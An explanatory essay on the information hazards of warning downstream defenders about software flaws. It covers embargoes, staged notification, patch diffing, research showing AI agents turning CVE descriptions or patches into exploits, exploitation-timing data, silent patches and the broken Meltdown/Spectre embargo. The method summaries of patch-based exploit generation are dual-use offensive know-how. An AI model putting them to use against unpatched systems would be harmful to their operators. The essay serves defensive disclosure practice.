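# Information hazards created when AI developers share findings with downstream defenders

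## How a warning to defenders can inform attackers

AI laboratories now use their models to search other people's software for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week of one programme, run with OpenAI, engineers at a security firm found hundreds of bugs and filed fixes or reports with 19 open-source projects. A laboratory can propose a repair but cannot install it on machines it does not own, so it has to warn the people who can.

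A serious flaw in widely used software may affect hundreds of organisations, and each one that learns of it could leak it. Outsiders can also see some of the steps defenders take in response. But an organisation that isn't told about the flaw can't protect anyone from it. OpenAI faced this problem with flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites. It spent two months preparing defences with maintainers and security providers, and its *Patch the Planet* records that the security company Wiz found the same flaws independently.

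The usual way to limit this risk is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately first and publishes it after a fix or a deadline. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University defines the practice as one meant to reduce an adversary's advantage while others are still mitigating the flaw. In CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, the question everyone involved keeps returning to is "Who else needs to know what, and when?"

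### One flaw, from discovery to installed fix

Suppose a laboratory's model finds a flaw in Larch, an imaginary open-source library that websites use to handle uploaded pictures. Anyone who knew of the flaw could take over a server that runs Larch. The laboratory's staff check the finding and build a proof of concept, a working demonstration that someone can exploit the flaw. An exploit is code or input that makes use of a vulnerability, so turning a proof of concept into a real attack can take little extra work. So far, only the laboratory knows about the flaw.

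The AI developer sends a private report to the upstream maintainer, the person or project that writes Larch and its official fix. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* page likewise asks reporters to write to the maintainers of the affected code and the security team, and to stay off public lists unless the issue is already public or trivial to discover. The report on Larch contains everything, including the flaw's location, its consequences and the proof of concept, but only a handful of people can read it.

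The laboratory and the maintainer agree on an embargo, a promise to keep the flaw secret until a set date. The embargo binds only those who agreed to it. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* points out that a vulnerability is an observable fact about the world, and anyone else who notices it may publish or use it. When someone else independently finds the same flaw, this is called rediscovery.

The maintainer then changes the code. If they do this in Larch's public repository, everyone who follows the project can see which lines changed before any user can install the new version. The maintainer can work in private instead, but then fewer people can review and test the fix.

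A distributor, which packages Larch as part of an operating system, then needs the fix to prepare its own version. It is the first of the downstream defenders, the organisations that must act on a flaw in software written by others. Its engineers receive the patch under embargo, and a competent engineer can usually work backwards from a patch to the flaw. Upstream authors tend to want to publish as soon as their own fix is ready, which exposes the users of every downstream product that has not yet been fixed. CERT/CC's *Response Pacing and Synchronization* acknowledges that coordinators, who pass information between finders and vendors, sometimes withhold notice from a vendor for this reason.

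A hosting provider runs Larch for thousands of customers and may be able to block attacks before a fix exists, so it has a good claim to early notice. It needs a description of the traffic to block, which reveals less than the full report but still a good deal. A security company that sells rules for recognising and stopping attacks needs something similar. Once the company ships a rule for Larch, the rule sits on customers' equipment, where people outside the embargo may be able to inspect it. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) asks in its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) that defenders write rules without including or implying anything that would help an attacker. That is hard to satisfy completely, since a rule has to match the attack to stop it.

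Even short notice of a flaw is useful to a security company. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, Space Rogue (2026) describes how colleagues at Semgrep used less than a day's warning of a serious flaw to add detections to their product and draft notices to customers. Another company then published its own blog post about six hours early, before the vendor had released a patch.

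A government agency may also want to hear about Larch, to protect public networks and to act as a go-between. Joint guidance from agencies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands presents government teams as one option for suppliers who want help with disclosure. The agencies also suggest that suppliers state their embargo periods openly, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*. Once an agency has the report, the laboratory no longer controls which officials read it.

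A few days before release, the Larch project posts a public announcement with the date, the name of the product and perhaps the worst that could happen. The OpenSSL project, which maintains widely used encryption software, did this on 28 April 2016, five days before it released fixes for several severe flaws. FIRST cites the case with approval because the delay gave users time to find their affected machines and arrange staff.

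On the release date, the patch becomes public along with an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw and the remedy, normally with a catalogue number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme. Attackers can then compare the old code with the new, a practice known as patch diffing. They can also look for the same mistake elsewhere. FIRST warns vendors that a published fix may reveal the same flaw in other companies' components.

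An advisory speeds up both defenders and attackers. The maintainer could try to avoid alerting attackers by including the fix in a routine update without mentioning it. But installing patches takes effort, and defenders often put it off unless they see a reason. CERT/CC therefore expects far fewer people to install a silent fix than one with a clear description.

The operator, who runs a website that uses Larch, comes last. The patch gap is the time between a fix's release and its installation, and for many operators it is long. Some must test the update first, some distrust the vendor's updates after bad experiences, and some do not know that their systems contain Larch. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) notes that a server can remain vulnerable even after the corrected package is installed, because a process started before the update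 may keep running the flawed code.

### Why a hint can be enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of danger an "information hazard". His paper *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

Bostrom sorted information hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea that a prepared person could develop without the details. An attention hazard arises when pointing at a subject raises the risk, even if the relevant ideas or data are already "known". Bostrom explains that an adversary has countless ways to do harm and faces "a vast search task" in picking a good one, so anybody who points to a promising option shortens the search.

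The proof of concept for Larch is a data hazard, and a sentence naming the general type of mistake is an idea hazard. The advance announcement contains neither, but it is still an attention hazard. Although Larch's flawed source code was already public, an attacker had no reason to spend a week searching it rather than one of ten thousand other libraries. The announcement gives the attacker that reason by confirming that Larch has a flaw to find.

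CERT/CC's advice on partial information is "Don't tease." In its experience, knowing that a vulnerability exists in some feature of a product is enough for a skilled person to find it. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement, but recent reports are consistent with it. Moussouris (2026) writes in *PHP2Shell* that "A hint is a disclosure in skilled hands." Madhavapeddy (2026) reports in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that his AI agents could find a flaw in software he maintains when he gave them only a rough idea of what the flaw concerned. He already knew what the flaw was, so this was not a blind test.

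CERT/CC's warning seems to contradict FIRST's approval of advance announcements, but the two are partly about different things. CERT/CC warns against hinting at a particular feature, while FIRST would allow an announcement to name a product or component but not the type of flaw or any changes to the source code. An attacker has much more to search in a large product than in a single feature. Five days' notice may also give defenders time to prepare and still be too short for most attackers to find the flaw, but that depends on how fast attackers can search, and AI models have made searching faster.

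Secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom observes that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the information is valuable. A maintainer who suddenly moves work on Larch out of public view might alert attackers in this way. Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to a hazard is to do nothing, because the information does more good than harm, so he does not treat secrecy as the default.

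### Who, when and how much

CERT/CC names three things a notifier can vary: "audience, timing, and amount of information released". Staged notification means deciding separately for each group whether to tell it, when, and how much.

A notifier has to decide whom to tell. The maintainer has to know, because nothing else can happen without a fix. After that the choices get harder, and CERT/CC asks what criteria a notifier would use to tell one service provider but not its competitor. Early notice protects the recipients' customers, but it also gives the recipients a commercial advantage.

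When each group is told depends on the work it must do. In CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy*, the people who write patches are told early because everyone else is waiting for their work, and those who only install patches can be told later. Information can leak through an email copied to the wrong person or careless talk at a conference, so CERT/CC's *Intentional or Accidental Leaks* advises participants to be ready at any moment to end the embargo and publish whatever advice they have.

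Of the things notifiers can vary in a warning, they probably use the amount of information least well. In the Larch case, the hosting provider needs to know what to block but may not need the proof of concept. The operator needs a date, a version number and a reason to act quickly.

Syed and Khan propose to enforce such distinctions in software. They treat a private report, an added recipient, a public advisory and an emergency notice as separate actions, each with its own requirements for evidence and human approval. Approval covers one exact text and one exact list of recipients, and it lapses if either changes. In a test on 675 cases they constructed themselves, the system accepted all 25 valid requests and refused all 650 invalid ones. When they removed the check on the audience, the system accepted 25 invalid requests. The test shows that the program applies its rules, but it cannot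 show that the rules would reduce leaks in practice. Syed and Khan also concede that people can leak information they were entitled to receive.

### How long a secret lasts: an illustration

Warning more defenders before a flaw becomes public raises the chance that it leaks early. In a simple calculation from CERT/CC, if each party has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking during a case, the flaw stays secret about 99% of the time with 10 parties, 90% with 100 and 37% with 1,000. CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors about the 2021 flaws in Log4j, a widely used logging library, and believes it missed some.

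That version leaves out the length of the embargo and the possibility of rediscovery. Suppose that each of *n* recipients leaks on any given day with probability *p*, and that outsiders rediscover the flaw on any given day with probability *r*. One recipient stays silent for one day with probability 1 − *p*. Over *t* days there are *n* × *t* such chances to leak, and *t* chances for outsiders to succeed. The probability that the secret survives is therefore

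(1 − *p*)^(*nt*) × (1 − *r*)^*t*

The numbers that follow are invented. Let *p* be 0.0002, or one leak per recipient every 5,000 days on average, and let *r* be 0.002. The laboratory tells 50 organisations about Larch and keeps the embargo for 90 days. The probability that the secret survives is then 0.34, even though each recipient is very reliable. Cutting the embargo to 30 days raises the probability to about 0.70, and so does keeping the 90 days but telling only 10 organisations. The two results match only because of the numbers chosen here. A shorter embargo reduces the risk of both leaks and rediscovery, whereas telling fewer organisations reduces only the risk of leaks.

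The difference shows if rediscovery becomes ten times likelier:

| Recipients | Days | Secret survives, *r* = 0.002 | Secret survives, *r* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.89 | 0.51 |

When rediscovery is frequent, trimming the list does little to protect a long embargo, and the embargo's length matters more. There are reasons to think *r* has risen. Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, complained in May 2026 that different people kept reporting the same bugs after running the same tools, and described AI-found bugs as "pretty much by definition not secret", as quoted in TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*. Coopersmith (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, quoted another maintainer who was tempted to stop handling any AI-found flaw under embargo, and thought that kernel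 and DNS developers seemed to agree. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, goes further, arguing that confidentiality matters much less than it used to because attackers can put the same questions to their own models.

These are impressions from busy maintainers, and duplicate reports probably over-represent the flaws that are easiest to find. Valsorda also thinks the scarce skill is now sorting real flaws from plausible false ones, and that attackers probably face the same bottleneck. If so, an official warning about Larch would save attackers some of that sorting, which is a reason for discretion. Frequent rediscovery is a reason to keep embargoes short, but hints can still help attackers while an embargo lasts.

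The formula wrongly treats leaks as independent events. Several recipients may share one mailing list, so one mistake exposes them all, and one company's early blog post can prompt others to publish. A partial leak can also raise *r*, because outsiders learn where to look. The value of *p* also varies between recipients. CERT/CC expects a broader audience to include more people who are unused to embargoes or have other priorities, which would make the fiftieth recipient riskier than the tenth.

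A larger omission is that the formula measures secrecy but not safety, which is the aim. Telling 10 organisations instead of 50 doubles the chance that the secret lasts 90 days, but the other 40 cannot protect anyone during that time, and they start work on the day the patch gap opens. A 30-day embargo ends too early if the maintainer needs 60 days to write a working fix.

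## What patches and bug descriptions reveal to attackers

Patch diffing, the comparison of old and new code, works because a fix has to change the software at or near the flaw. An attacker can study only the few lines that changed, which often reveal the type of mistake as well as its location. If the new version of Larch, the imaginary picture library, rejects a kind of file that the old version accepted, a reader can infer that such files were dangerous. A vaguely worded advisory doesn't prevent this, because the information is in the code.

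Many vendors release only compiled programs, which are much harder to read than source code. This slows attackers who compare the patched and unpatched versions, but it doesn't stop them. By 2008, security researchers had tools that listed the differences between two compiled versions, and some had used them to work out exploits by hand.

### Exploits generated from patches

In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues tried to automate the creation of exploits from patches. Their system had to compare a vulnerable program with its patched version and generate an input that triggered the flaw in the old version but was harmless in the new one. They tested it on five components that Microsoft had patched through Windows Update, and it succeeded on all five. The times below include both the comparison of the two versions and the fastest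 method that worked.

| Component | What the exploit did | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer | Crashed it; took control after repeated attempts | 6 min 18 s |
| Web server filter | Read files in protected folders | 28 s |
| Network driver | Froze the whole system | 3 min 6 s |
| Graphics interface | Crashed the program; took control after repeated attempts | 1 min 59 s |
| PNG image handling | Crashed the program; took control after repeated attempts | 2 min 11 s |

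As far as the researchers knew, nobody had published an exploit for three of these flaws, so the system was not simply reproducing public work.

Brumley and colleagues handled only flaws in which a program fails to check its input and the patch adds the missing check. They tried three methods, and no single method worked on all five components. They also defined an exploit broadly, as any input that makes the program do something unsafe, which includes a simple crash. Their five successes show that a patch can be used to produce an exploit, but not how often this would work on other patches.

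In *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), the security company Errata Security focused on that definition and called the paper overstated, because getting from a patch to a fully working exploit takes many steps and the system automated one of them, in certain cases. This is a fair description of the work an attacker still had to do in 2008, but it undersells the results a little, since reading protected files is already a useful attack. Brumley and colleagues had conceded that their techniques would not always work, but argued that defenders should estimate attackers' abilities conservatively, so anyone who has received a patch "should be considered armed with an exploit".

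What worried them most was the way vendors delivered patches. An earlier study had found that Windows Update needed about 24 hours to hear from 80% of the internet addresses that checked it for a new patch. If an exploit takes minutes to generate, whoever downloads the patch first could attack machines whose owners have had no chance to install it. They discussed several ways to close this window:

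- A vendor could obfuscate the patch, burying the important change among many irrelevant ones. It is hard to know how much obfuscation is enough, and too much could slow the software down.
- A vendor could send out the patch in encrypted form over a day or more, then publish a short key that unlocks it for everyone at once. Machines that are offline when the key comes out would still miss it. Everybody would also wait longer for a finished fix, which is awkward if a few attackers already know about the flaw.
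- Computers could pass the patch to one another over a peer-to-peer network, so that it spreads faster than a central server can send it. Brumley and colleagues weren't sure that this would be fast enough.

Only peer-to-peer delivery has clearly entered wide use. Windows 10, released in 2015, included Delivery Optimization, which lets computers fetch parts of updates from each other, although Microsoft promotes it mainly as a way to save bandwidth. Neither encrypting patches and releasing the key later nor obfuscating security fixes appears to have become normal practice for any mainstream operating system. Both would do little for a project like Larch, because its maintainers publish their source code.

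### What a description is worth

Attackers can learn from a flaw's public description as well as from its patch. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues measured how much a description helped an AI agent, meaning a language model that can take actions through software tools. They tested whether GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could exploit 15 known flaws in open-source software in a closed test environment. It exploited 13 of them (87%) when given the public description from the CVE catalogue, but only one (7%) without it. The nine other models exploited none, even with the description.

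All of those models are long out of date, but the experiment's design is still useful. The researchers either gave or withheld the description and kept the flaws, the agent and its tools the same. The difference of 80 percentage points therefore roughly measures how much the description helped that agent with those flaws. It doesn't measure the attention hazard, because even without a description, the agent was working on a program that the researchers knew to be vulnerable.

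The description seems to have done more than save the agent a search. Without one, GPT-4 identified the correct flaw in a third of the cases but exploited only one of the five it identified, so knowing roughly what was wrong was usually not enough. The description may also have helped by adding detail, or by confirming that the flaw was real and worth the agent's remaining effort.

The 87% figure is usually read with too little caution. It is the share of flaws the agent exploited in at least one of five attempts, and the success rate for a single attempt was 40%. Because the test covered only 15 flaws, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98% with the description and from almost zero to 32% without it. These intervals show that the difference is large, but not how large. The flaws were also not a random sample. Fang and colleagues kept only those they could reproduce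 in open-source software, and five of the 15 were of one common type of website flaw. The agent could search the web, so it may sometimes have benefited from other people's published accounts of a flaw. Memorization is a smaller concern, because the agent exploited nine of the 11 flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended.

### Experiments that vary the information

Some of the same researchers later wrote in *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) that the earlier work covered too few flaws and tested only one kind of attack on each. *CVE-Bench* uses 40 critical-severity flaws in web applications and counts any of eight kinds of damage as a success. The agent gets a high-level public description of the flaw in one setting and has to find the flaw itself in the other.

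The results section gives the best agents' success rate within five attempts as 25% with the description and 13% without it, but the introduction gives 13% as the rate with a description. If the results section is right, the description roughly doubled the success rate, whereas in the 2024 experiment it multiplied the rate by 13. A description helps an attacker most when they can use it well but could not have found the flaw alone. The agents here succeeded less often with a description than those in the 2024 experiment, perhaps because the flaws were harder, and somewhat more often without one.

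Zhu and colleagues themselves needed between 5 and 24 hours to set up each vulnerable application and reproduce an exploit for it. Fang and colleagues had assumed that a human expert would take 30 minutes per flaw, which was probably too low, when they calculated that GPT-4, at $8.80 per exploit, was 2.8 times cheaper.

Later tests divide the information more finely. *CyberGym* (2025) has four levels. At the first, the agent gets only the vulnerable source code. The second adds a written description of the flaw, the third adds a record of the crash it causes, and the fourth adds the patch. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) uses three levels for websites. The agent first gets the application's address, then which of its pages are vulnerable, then the type of each flaw. The middle level corresponds closely to Bostrom's attention hazard, since the agent learns where to look but not what is wrong there.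 A notifier deciding whether to name a component in an advance announcement is choosing between the same levels.

Without a patch or bug description to point to it, a flaw can take a very long time to find. *CyberGym* cites an earlier finding that automated tools that bombard programs with unusual inputs took a median of 324 days to expose flaws in a large set of open-source projects. AI agents are faster, but they do not reliably find any particular flaw. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), agents had 90 minutes and $10 per run to find and repair a flaw in a program, across 615 tasks. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, crashed the program in 24.9% of runs and produced a repair that passed the program's tests in 19.2%. Only 7.6% of runs produced a repair that also stopped the crash the benchmark's designers had in mind. The agents often found real problems other than the intended one.

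When the researchers gave the same agent a working demonstration of each flaw and a crash record, it repaired 82.3% of the flaws. Detail also helps defenders a great deal, so leaving it out of a warning makes flaws harder for them to repair. The models in that comparison date from around the end of 2025, so the unaided figures probably understate what models can do in late 2026.

*PoCEvolve* (2026) comes closest to the situation on the day a fix appears. The system received the patch and the vulnerable code, but no written report, and had to produce a proof of concept. It succeeded on 58.4% of 190 flaws in JavaScript packages, compared with 48.4% for an earlier system given the same material and 19.5% for simply asking the model. The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model from 2024, so these figures are closer to a floor than to what a well-equipped attacker could do now. The experiment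 did not include a comparison without the patch, so it cannot show how much the patch added, but it does show that for many flaws an attacker who has the patch does not need the description.

The core of an operating system is a harder target than JavaScript packages, but attacking it has become affordable too. *Aftershock* (2026), a November study of the Linux kernel and its use in Android phones, concludes that agents can now turn publicly disclosed kernel flaws into exploits for hundreds of dollars each, work that used to take specialist knowledge and a lot of manual effort. Attackers also may not need a model that its developer can monitor or withdraw, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. *SoK* (2026), a survey of what models can do in vulnerability research, lists an October 2026 study by the research group Epoch AI titled *Open-weight AI models can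 exploit the patch gap*.

### How soon real attacks follow

These experiments show what a capable attacker could do with a patch or a description. Records of real attacks are more reassuring in one respect, because most public descriptions lead to no observed attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, covers January 2025 to August 2026. Monthly disclosures doubled during 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, but the group saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed that year, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026).

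The number of exploited flaws is growing. Google's analysts counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. They separate zero-days, which attackers exploit before the vendor knows of them or has a patch, from n-days, which already have a public patch. Most of the growth came from n-days, and the published averages roughly support this. Attackers used about 8 zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, which leaves about 2.6 n-days a month in 2025 and 6.6 in 2026. Zero-days were still the majority, but n-day exploitation grew much faster.

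Google's analysts suspect that AI is part of the reason. In September, they called it "possible" that attackers find it easier to have models analyse patches, announcements and proofs of concept than to search for new flaws (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Google*, a news report for The Record). By November, there was at least one confirmed case of AI being used to turn patches into attacks. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes an exposed server on which Google's analysts found an automated operation that used newly released patches for popular web applications to write and launch attacks with no person involved. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

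One server is little evidence of how common this is. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found AI in just 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026. The true share may be higher, because investigators can't always tell whether an attacker had a model's help. Google's analysts also complain about the many AI-written exploits that don't work, which fits Valsorda's view that attackers have a sorting problem too.

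The most relevant case for an AI laboratory in the September report is a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which a research agent built by Hacktron AI found. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more were doing so within seven. Finding the flaw helped defenders, but attackers reached some of them before they had installed the patch.

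#### Why the averages mislead

Reports on this subject often quote the mean time to exploit. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates it at −7 days for 2025. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives earlier figures of 63 days for 2018 and −1 day for 2024. This mean does not measure how fast attackers work from patches. It can fall below zero only because it includes zero-days, which are exploited before a patch exists and count as negative.

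In an invented example, attackers exploit seven flaws 15 days before a patch and three flaws 30 days after, so the mean time from patch to exploitation is −1.5 days. If attackers became twice as fast at using patches and exploited those three flaws after 15 days, the mean would drop to −6 days. It would also drop to −6 days if their speed stayed the same but one of the three became a zero-day, exploited 15 days before its patch like the other seven. Publishing patches becomes more dangerous only in the first case, so a drop in the mean doesn't by itself show that it has.

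Zero-days also outnumber n-days among flaws exploited in practice. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, a post on Google's security forum (matthewnichols, 2024), reports that 97 of the 138 exploited flaws Mandiant analysed for 2023 were zero-days and 41 were n-days. In July 2026, the Zero Day Clock reported a mean time-to-exploit of −8 hours, with zero-days making up more than 80% of the exploits it tracked. Its figure for 2025 was 21.5 days, as IT Brief New Zealand reports, while Mandiant's for the same year was −7 days. The two projects track different flaws, and one measures from public disclosure while the other measures from the release of a patch.

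The n-days alone are a better guide. Mandiant's breakdown for 2023, reported in CPO Magazine, shows that attackers exploited 12% of them within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. Only two took longer than six months. Many defenders therefore had a few weeks, but more recent figures suggest that they now have less. In *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, Pogorelec (2026) takes the headline figure from Rapid7, whose data also show that attackers exploit high-severity flaws within three days on average. Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws, now plans as though exploitation follows a patch immediately. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) calls this model reasonable but imperfect.

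*The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) gives a much slower estimate, based on the catalogue of exploited flaws kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Across 1,656 flaws, the median time from publication to confirmed exploitation was 272 days, and only 23% were confirmed as exploited within a week. Heaton counts a flaw as exploited from the date the agency lists it, which may be long after the first attack. The catalogue also began only in 2021, so older flaws could not have been listed sooner. Counts of recent flaws have the opposite bias, because the slow attacks have not happened yet. Attackers probably move faster than Heaton's median implies, but he is right that they keep using old flaws for years.

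The timing of attacks also depends on more than what information is available. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that Mandiant, again for 2023, found no consistent correlation between the public release of an exploit and the timing of attacks. Some flaws are too hard to use or expose nothing worth stealing, so publishing more about them changes little. Disclosure is most dangerous when a flaw is valuable and attackers lack only the information to exploit it. BeyondTrust's software was an obvious candidate because it gives access to other companies' systems.

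Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit. If organisations patched at a steady rate with that median, only about 3% would have finished by the fourth day, when attacks on BeyondTrust's customers had begun. Organisations usually patch urgent flaws faster at the start, so 3% is too low for a well-publicised flaw, though less clearly so for one whose fix nobody has labelled urgent.

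### Silent patches

A vendor that worries about attackers reading its fixes may be tempted to release a silent patch, one that does not mention security. The argument for this is that attackers have limited time, and in a large project they would have to search through many harmless changes to find the one that matters. Meanwhile, some users will install the update as usual and be protected before attackers find the flaw. The vendor can publish the details later, when fewer machines are exposed.

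The usual objection to silent fixes is that they make it harder for defenders to recognize an urgent update than for attackers to find the flaw. An attacker has every reason to study a popular product closely and needs to do so only once, while a defender may be responsible for hundreds of products and has to decide which updates can wait. CERT/CC has doubts about silent fixes because an unlabeled security fix looks like any other update that might break something.

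In a simple model of this disagreement, the share of machines still unpatched after *t* days is e^(−*t*/τ), where τ is the average number of days owners take to install the fix. If attacks begin on day *a*, the share exposed at that moment is e^(−*a*/τ). Silence increases both *a* and τ, so it leaves fewer machines exposed when attacks begin only if it slows attackers by a larger factor than it slows defenders.

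Suppose, with invented numbers, that an announced fix has a patching time constant τ of 20 days and draws attacks on day 3, when about 86% of machines are still exposed. If keeping quiet about the fix triples τ to 60 days, attacks must start no earlier than day 9 for the share of exposed machines to be no higher. If they start on day 5, 92% of machines are exposed, and the remaining owners patch more slowly from then on unless someone tells them why the fix is urgent.

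So silence makes most sense for software that updates itself. When a browser installs its own fixes, the wording of the release notes hardly affects τ, and any delay to attackers is a gain. Silence makes least sense for servers whose operators test each update and choose when to apply it, as many organisations do with software like Larch.

AI weakens the argument for silence by shortening attackers' search for security fixes. *From LLMs to Agents* (2025) tests how well language models and agents can distinguish these fixes from other changes, a use it described as unexplored. Such a filter can be wrong fairly often and still help an attacker, because each false alarm wastes only some computing time. Defenders can run the same filter, but a model's alert gives them less reason to interrupt business operations than a vendor's notice does.

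Many fixes also go unannounced for a while without anyone intending it. *PoCEvolve* reports that a flaw's patch and its public disclosure rarely appear at the same time. When the patch comes first, an attacker who follows the project's code can start work on an attack while most defenders are still waiting for an advisory. *PoCEvolve* also reports that more than 70% of the patches for catalogued flaws come with no test files that would help a downstream user confirm the problem.

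A vendor can announce that an update fixes a serious security flaw and should be installed at once, but withhold the description for a few days. This gives operators a reason to act. It also alerts attackers that the release is worth comparing with the previous one, but denies them whatever the description would have added to the patch. The experiments suggest that this additional information is shrinking. Meanwhile, without a description, some defenders cannot tell whether their own configuration is vulnerable, and those who cannot patch yet do not know what to block.

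## The broken embargo on Meltdown and Spectre, 2017–2018

In late 2017, Linux and Windows developers began releasing a security fix whose real purpose they had agreed to keep secret. The fix defended against Meltdown, which, along with the related flaw Spectre, affected processors in computers around the world. The flaws let a program read memory that the processor should have kept from it, which could hold passwords, encryption keys or another person's documents.

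No single company could fix the flaws. Chip makers had to supply new microcode (the low-level code inside a processor), operating systems had to change how they managed memory, and cloud companies had to install the updates on servers that many customers shared. Manion (2018) told the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Art Manion* that even with these fixes, only newly designed chips would fully resolve most of the flaws. Manion managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, which learned of the flaws on the day they became public.

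### Seven months of secrecy

On 1 June 2017, Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm. According to The Verge (2018), he asked the three companies to identify and notify anyone else affected, and to share no more than necessary. He had not yet told the rest of Google. Project Zero normally publishes after 90 days, which would have been 30 August, but TechTarget reports that it granted an extension on 7 August. The companies eventually settled on 9 January 2018, the day of Microsoft's monthly security update.

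More people learned of the flaws because each fix depended on somebody else's work. Arm licenses processor designs to other companies and told some of them within ten days, according to *Testimony of Joyce Kim* (Kim, 2018). These partners build their own processors on Arm's architecture, so Arm could not know whether their chips were vulnerable. Partners that use Arm's finished designs heard only in January, since Arm would be giving them the fix anyway. Intel (2018) told Congress that it waited until the mitigations were well developed before informing computer makers and cloud providers. A count of companies probably understates how many people knew, since Microsoft's *Mitigating speculative execution side channel hardware vulnerabilities* (2018) mentions hundreds of employees working on the response at that company alone.

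Some people joined the group bound by the embargo after finding the flaw themselves. On 3 December, researchers at Graz University of Technology in Austria finished a working exploit and emailed Intel at once. Nine days later, Intel replied that it already knew about the flaw and that the matter was secret, and told them when they could publish. This rediscovery did no harm because the researchers reported it, but an attacker would have kept quiet, and Intel would not have known that someone else had found the flaw.

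The timeline below draws mainly on The Verge, with Intel's notice to computer makers from TechTarget.

| Date | Inside the embargo | In public view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | Horn reports the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm | |
| July | Google's incident response team learns of them | Researcher Anders Fogh describes a similar attack that he could not get to work |
| Late October | | Linux developers see a proposal to change how the system manages memory |
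| November | Intel first tells computer makers, on the 29th | A similar change appears in test versions of Windows |
| 3 December | The Graz researchers report their exploit to Intel | |
| 14 December | | Amazon warns cloud customers about restarts on 5 January |
| 18 December | | Linus Torvalds accepts the first parts of the Linux change |
| 26 December | | An AMD engineer explains why AMD's chips don't need it |
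| 2 January 2018 | | The Register reports a flaw in Intel's processors |
| 3 January | Google ends the embargo | An outsider posts evidence of a working exploit, and the researchers publish that afternoon |
| 9 January | Planned end of the embargo | |

### How outsiders worked it out

Linux is developed on public mailing lists, so its programmers could hide the reason for the change but not the change itself. Corbet (2017) described it on 20 December in *The current state of kernel page-table isolation*, an article for the Linux news site LWN. He observed that developers would ordinarily debate such a fundamental change for years, especially one that slowed computers by about 5%. Yet Torvalds had accepted the first parts at a stage when he normally takes only important fixes, and he expected developers to add the change to older versions of Linux too. Corbet concluded that it had "all the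 markings of a security patch" being prepared against a deadline.

The official justification for the Linux page table isolation patches did not explain the hurry. The change was supposed to protect a feature that places the kernel, the core of the operating system, at a random location in memory so that attackers can't easily find it. On 1 January, an anonymous blogger pointed out in *The mysterious case of the Linux Page Table Isolation patches* (python sweetness, 2018) that researchers were always finding new ways around that feature, so nobody would rush to slow down every Linux server to save it. The blogger also found it odd that someone had removed comments from the code, that the main document describing the work was missing, and that people from Intel, Amazon and Google were copied on the messages. Experts who would normally have written about such a change were silent, which the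 blogger took as a sign that they already knew the reason for it.

From these signs the blogger correctly inferred that a serious hardware flaw was under embargo and that it mattered to cloud companies. The blogger's guesses about the nature of the flaw were less accurate. One guess was a new form of Rowhammer, an unrelated weakness in memory chips. In Bostrom's terms, the haste and the thin excuse had created an attention hazard.

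AMD supplied much of the missing detail about the flaw. The new Linux code treated all processors of the common x86 type as insecure, including AMD's, and would have slowed AMD's processors to provide protection they did not need. On 26 December, Lendacky (2017), in *x86/cpu, x86/pti*, proposed changing two lines to exempt them. In explaining why, he mentioned "speculative" memory references, which processors make when they guess what a program will do next. Chris Williams, an editor at The Register, told The Verge that no one had brought this up before and that the message was "the trigger" for his site's story.

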